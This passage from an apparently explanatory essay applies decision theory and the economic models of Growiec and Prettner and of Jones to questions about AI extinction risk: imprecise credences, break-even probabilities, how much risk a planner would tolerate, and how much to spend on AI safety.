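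People's comparisons also suggest that their beliefs are imprecise. Suppose an official can't say whether extinction given TAI is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn in which 100 of 1,000 balls are red. If her credence in extinction were exactly 10%, she would think the draw more likely once one more ball was painted red. But she probably still couldn't say. A range from 1% to 50% describes her beliefs better than any single number in it, and also shows other people how little evidence she has.

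A set of probabilities doesn't always determine what to do. On a common rule, an option is permissible if at least one probability in the set favours it. Elga objected in 2010 that rules like this permit bad sequences of choices. Suppose the official puts the chance that alignment is hard between 10% and 80%, and someone offers her two investments, one straight after the other:

| Investment | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard |
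|---|---|---|
| A | Gains $15 million | Loses $10 million |
| B | Loses $10 million | Gains $15 million |
| Both | Gains $5 million | Gains $5 million |

Investment A loses money on average if the chance that alignment is hard is above 60%, and B does if it is below 40%. Her set includes probabilities above 60% and below 40%, so she may refuse A and then B, and miss the $5 million that accepting both would guarantee. Someone with a single probability would accept at least one of them.

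The main reply is that she should choose a plan for both offers. Refusing both is worse than accepting both at every probability in her set, so no sensible plan includes two refusals, and if she refuses A, she should accept B. Elga anticipated this reply and asked why a past refusal should make any difference. Once A is gone, she is in the same position as someone who was only ever offered B, and that person may refuse it. Defenders of imprecise credence answer that it is rational to care whether one's choices fit together. This seems convincing for a government, which draws up budgets and can foresee many of its choices. It is less convincing if the second offer is a surprise.

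### When the exact value changes a decision

A government with a range of probabilities can still act whenever every number in the range favours the same option. Suppose a precaution costs c and removes a fraction r of the risk, and extinction would be a loss of L. With p as the probability of extinction, the precaution is worth its cost if

p × r × L > c, or p > c / (rL)

If the precaution removes a tenth of the risk and its downsides are as bad as a 0.05% chance of extinction, the break-even probability is 0.5%. Four of the five advisers would take the precaution, and so would a government that used any of the four averages. If the downsides are twenty times as bad, the break-even probability is 10%, and only the mean of 23%, of the four averages, would lead a government to take it.

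The break-even probability depends only on the costs and benefits, so even someone who thinks p(doom) estimates are too unreliable to base policy on can calculate it. The decision then depends on whether p(doom|TAI) is above or below it, which may be easier to agree on than an exact value. Economists have tried to calculate the break-even probability for the largest decision, whether to build transformative AI at all.

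### How much risk Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts

Growiec and Prettner compare two futures. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With a takeover by an AI whose goals are good, it grows much faster, by 30% a year in their main example, but there is a one-off chance p that the AI is misaligned and everyone dies at once. If W₀ is the total welfare without a takeover and W₁ is the total with a successful one, the planner accepts the gamble if (1 − p)W₁ is at least W₀. The highest tolerable risk is therefore

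p* = 1 − W₀/W₁

This is a risk given takeover, so it equals p(doom|TAI) only if transformative AI is certain to take over.

Welfare depends on how much people value extra consumption. Growiec and Prettner use a standard formula,

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and u(C) becomes log C when θ is 1. Death has a utility of zero. The parameter θ measures risk aversion, and a higher value means that extra consumption matters less to people who are already rich. Growiec and Prettner also discount future welfare at various yearly rates. The table gives the highest risk the planner would tolerate for 30% growth.

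| Risk aversion (θ) | Discount rate 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Undefined | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

In the undefined case, welfare is infinite in both futures. Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, so their main result is that a planner should reject any immediate risk above 0.28%.

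The tolerated risk falls sharply when θ rises above 1 because utility then has an upper limit. With a θ of 2, for example, utility is 1 − 1/C, so its limit is 1. People who consume 100 times the minimum already have a utility of 0.99. Infinite wealth would raise that only to 1, and death would reduce it to 0, so they shouldn't accept a risk of death above 1% in exchange for infinite wealth. With a θ of 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and enough growth can make up for a large risk.

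Growiec and Prettner also consider a takeover that is certain to end in extinction, but only after a delay. In their preferred case, the planner accepts this only if humanity has at least 196 years of rapid growth first. 42 years would be enough if θ were 1. If the danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner in their preferred case never accepts it.

### What the planner would pay

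If transformative AI is coming anyway, the planner can ask how much consumption to give up each year, for ever, to be sure that it turns out well. Growiec and Prettner calculate this only for a θ of 1, because with higher values the planner would give up nearly everything. These are their results for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate:

| Danger avoided | Share of consumption given up each year |
|---|---|
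| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| 10% risk of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| The same, plus a 10% risk of extinction after 50 years if the first doesn't happen | 94% |
| The same two dangers at 1% each | 25% |

People who paid the 87.5% would have to live on an eighth of what they could otherwise consume, but at 30% growth they would be back to their starting level in seven years. The payment buys complete safety, which nobody knows how to provide. The table therefore shows how much safety would be worth, but not how much to spend on the research currently available.

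### Jones on whether to take the gamble

The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, asks a similar question about one-off risk. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% with it. Jones also considers an AI so productive that consumption becomes infinite at once, and an AI that halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. His cutoffs are:

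| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption isn't worth an 8% chance of extinction. Longer lives reverse this result, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both keep people alive, and extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. In Jones's example, the same number of people are born each year and the planner doesn't discount the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles total welfare, so the planner would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it.

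More concern for the future can raise or lower the cutoff. If AI only raises consumption, a planner who cares more about future generations accepts less risk, because extinction is a greater loss to them. If AI also halves the death rate, those generations benefit too, and with very little discounting the cutoff rises above 90%.

Many people will think this shows a flaw in the model. In the LessWrong discussion *chad jones paper modeling ai and x risk vs growth*, one commenter complained that it "massively overvalues options that risk extinction" because it leaves out the real arguments against extinction. Jones acknowledges part of this. His planner is indifferent between the certain death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance that everyone dies, whereas many people think the second is much worse. Anyone who agrees should use lower cutoffs than his.

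### Why the two sets of cutoffs differ so much

With a risk aversion of 2, Jones accepts a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, while Growiec and Prettner accept only about 0.001% for 30% growth. Most of this gap comes from the different values they place on a year of life. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption, based on the figures American policymakers use.

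Growiec and Prettner don't match their model to such a figure. Their cutoffs fit their formula only if people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. They seem to have used annual consumption in dollars, which implies that a person can survive on one dollar a year. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption when θ is 1.5, and about 47,000 years when θ is 2. People don't value life that highly in practice, since they take risky jobs for modest extra pay.

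If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the tolerable risk in Growiec and Prettner's preferred case rises from 0.28% to about 16%. With a θ of 2, it rises from 0.0012% to about 8%. Their main conclusion, that a planner would want transformative AI to be almost completely safe, therefore depends on an implausibly high value of life. Their results on willingness to pay are much more robust because they use a θ of 1, which implies a less extreme value. The planner would still give up about 80% of consumption to avoid a 10% risk.

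### Jones on how much to spend

In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. During the Covid pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

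Unlike Growiec and Prettner, he allows for the possibility that money doesn't buy much safety. The risk after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, and α measures how well spending works. In his main case, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, even if future generations count for nothing.

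Jones also varies these assumptions at random and finds that the best share averages more than 8% of GDP. It is at least 1% in most cases, and zero only when the risk is low and the spending works badly. Solving his equation for the five advisers' estimates, with everything else as in his main case, shows how the answer changes with the risk:

| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best spending, share of GDP |
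|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 90% | 60% |

Spending to reduce the risk becomes worthwhile when the risk reaches about 0.24%. Above 1%, the best amount to spend rises much more slowly than the risk. An adviser who puts the risk at 20% would therefore recommend only three times the budget of one who puts it at 1%, and both budgets are far larger than anything governments spend now.

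### Choices that depend on the number and choices that don't

The case for spending much more on safety therefore holds across nearly the whole range of published estimates. Opponents must either put p(doom|TAI) well below 1% or argue that the money would achieve very little. The second argument is more promising, because there may not be enough good researchers or ideas to absorb 1% of GDP, and Jones's effectiveness figures are guesses.

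Whether a short delay is worthwhile depends less on the level of risk than on how much the delay would reduce it. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while the risk is falling, but he doesn't model this. In his cutoff model, postponing 10% growth by a year reduces welfare about as much as a 0.2% chance of extinction if risk aversion is 2 and lives don't get longer. If risk aversion is near 1 and lives do get longer, the loss is equivalent to about a 1.1% chance. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if safety researchers can use it to cut the risk from 10% to 8%, but lowering extinction risk can't justify the delay for someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1%.

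Whether to build transformative AI at all depends much more on the number, and even the choice of average can matter. Jones's cutoff for 10% growth and a risk aversion of 2 is 4.9%. The geometric mean of the five advisers' probabilities, 3.9%, is below that, so it would justify building, but the median, the pooled odds and the mean are all above it. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 29% and all four averages would justify building. With a risk aversion of 3 and no change in the death rate, the cutoff is 1.9% and none of them would. People who agree that p(doom|TAI) is 10% can still disagree about whether to go ahead if they value longer lives or greater wealth differently.

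These cutoffs also assume a planner who weighs everyone's welfare, but no such planner will make the decision. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company executives to make it, and think such people are unusually willing to take risks. Competition may also push them to go ahead at a level of risk that most people affected would refuse.
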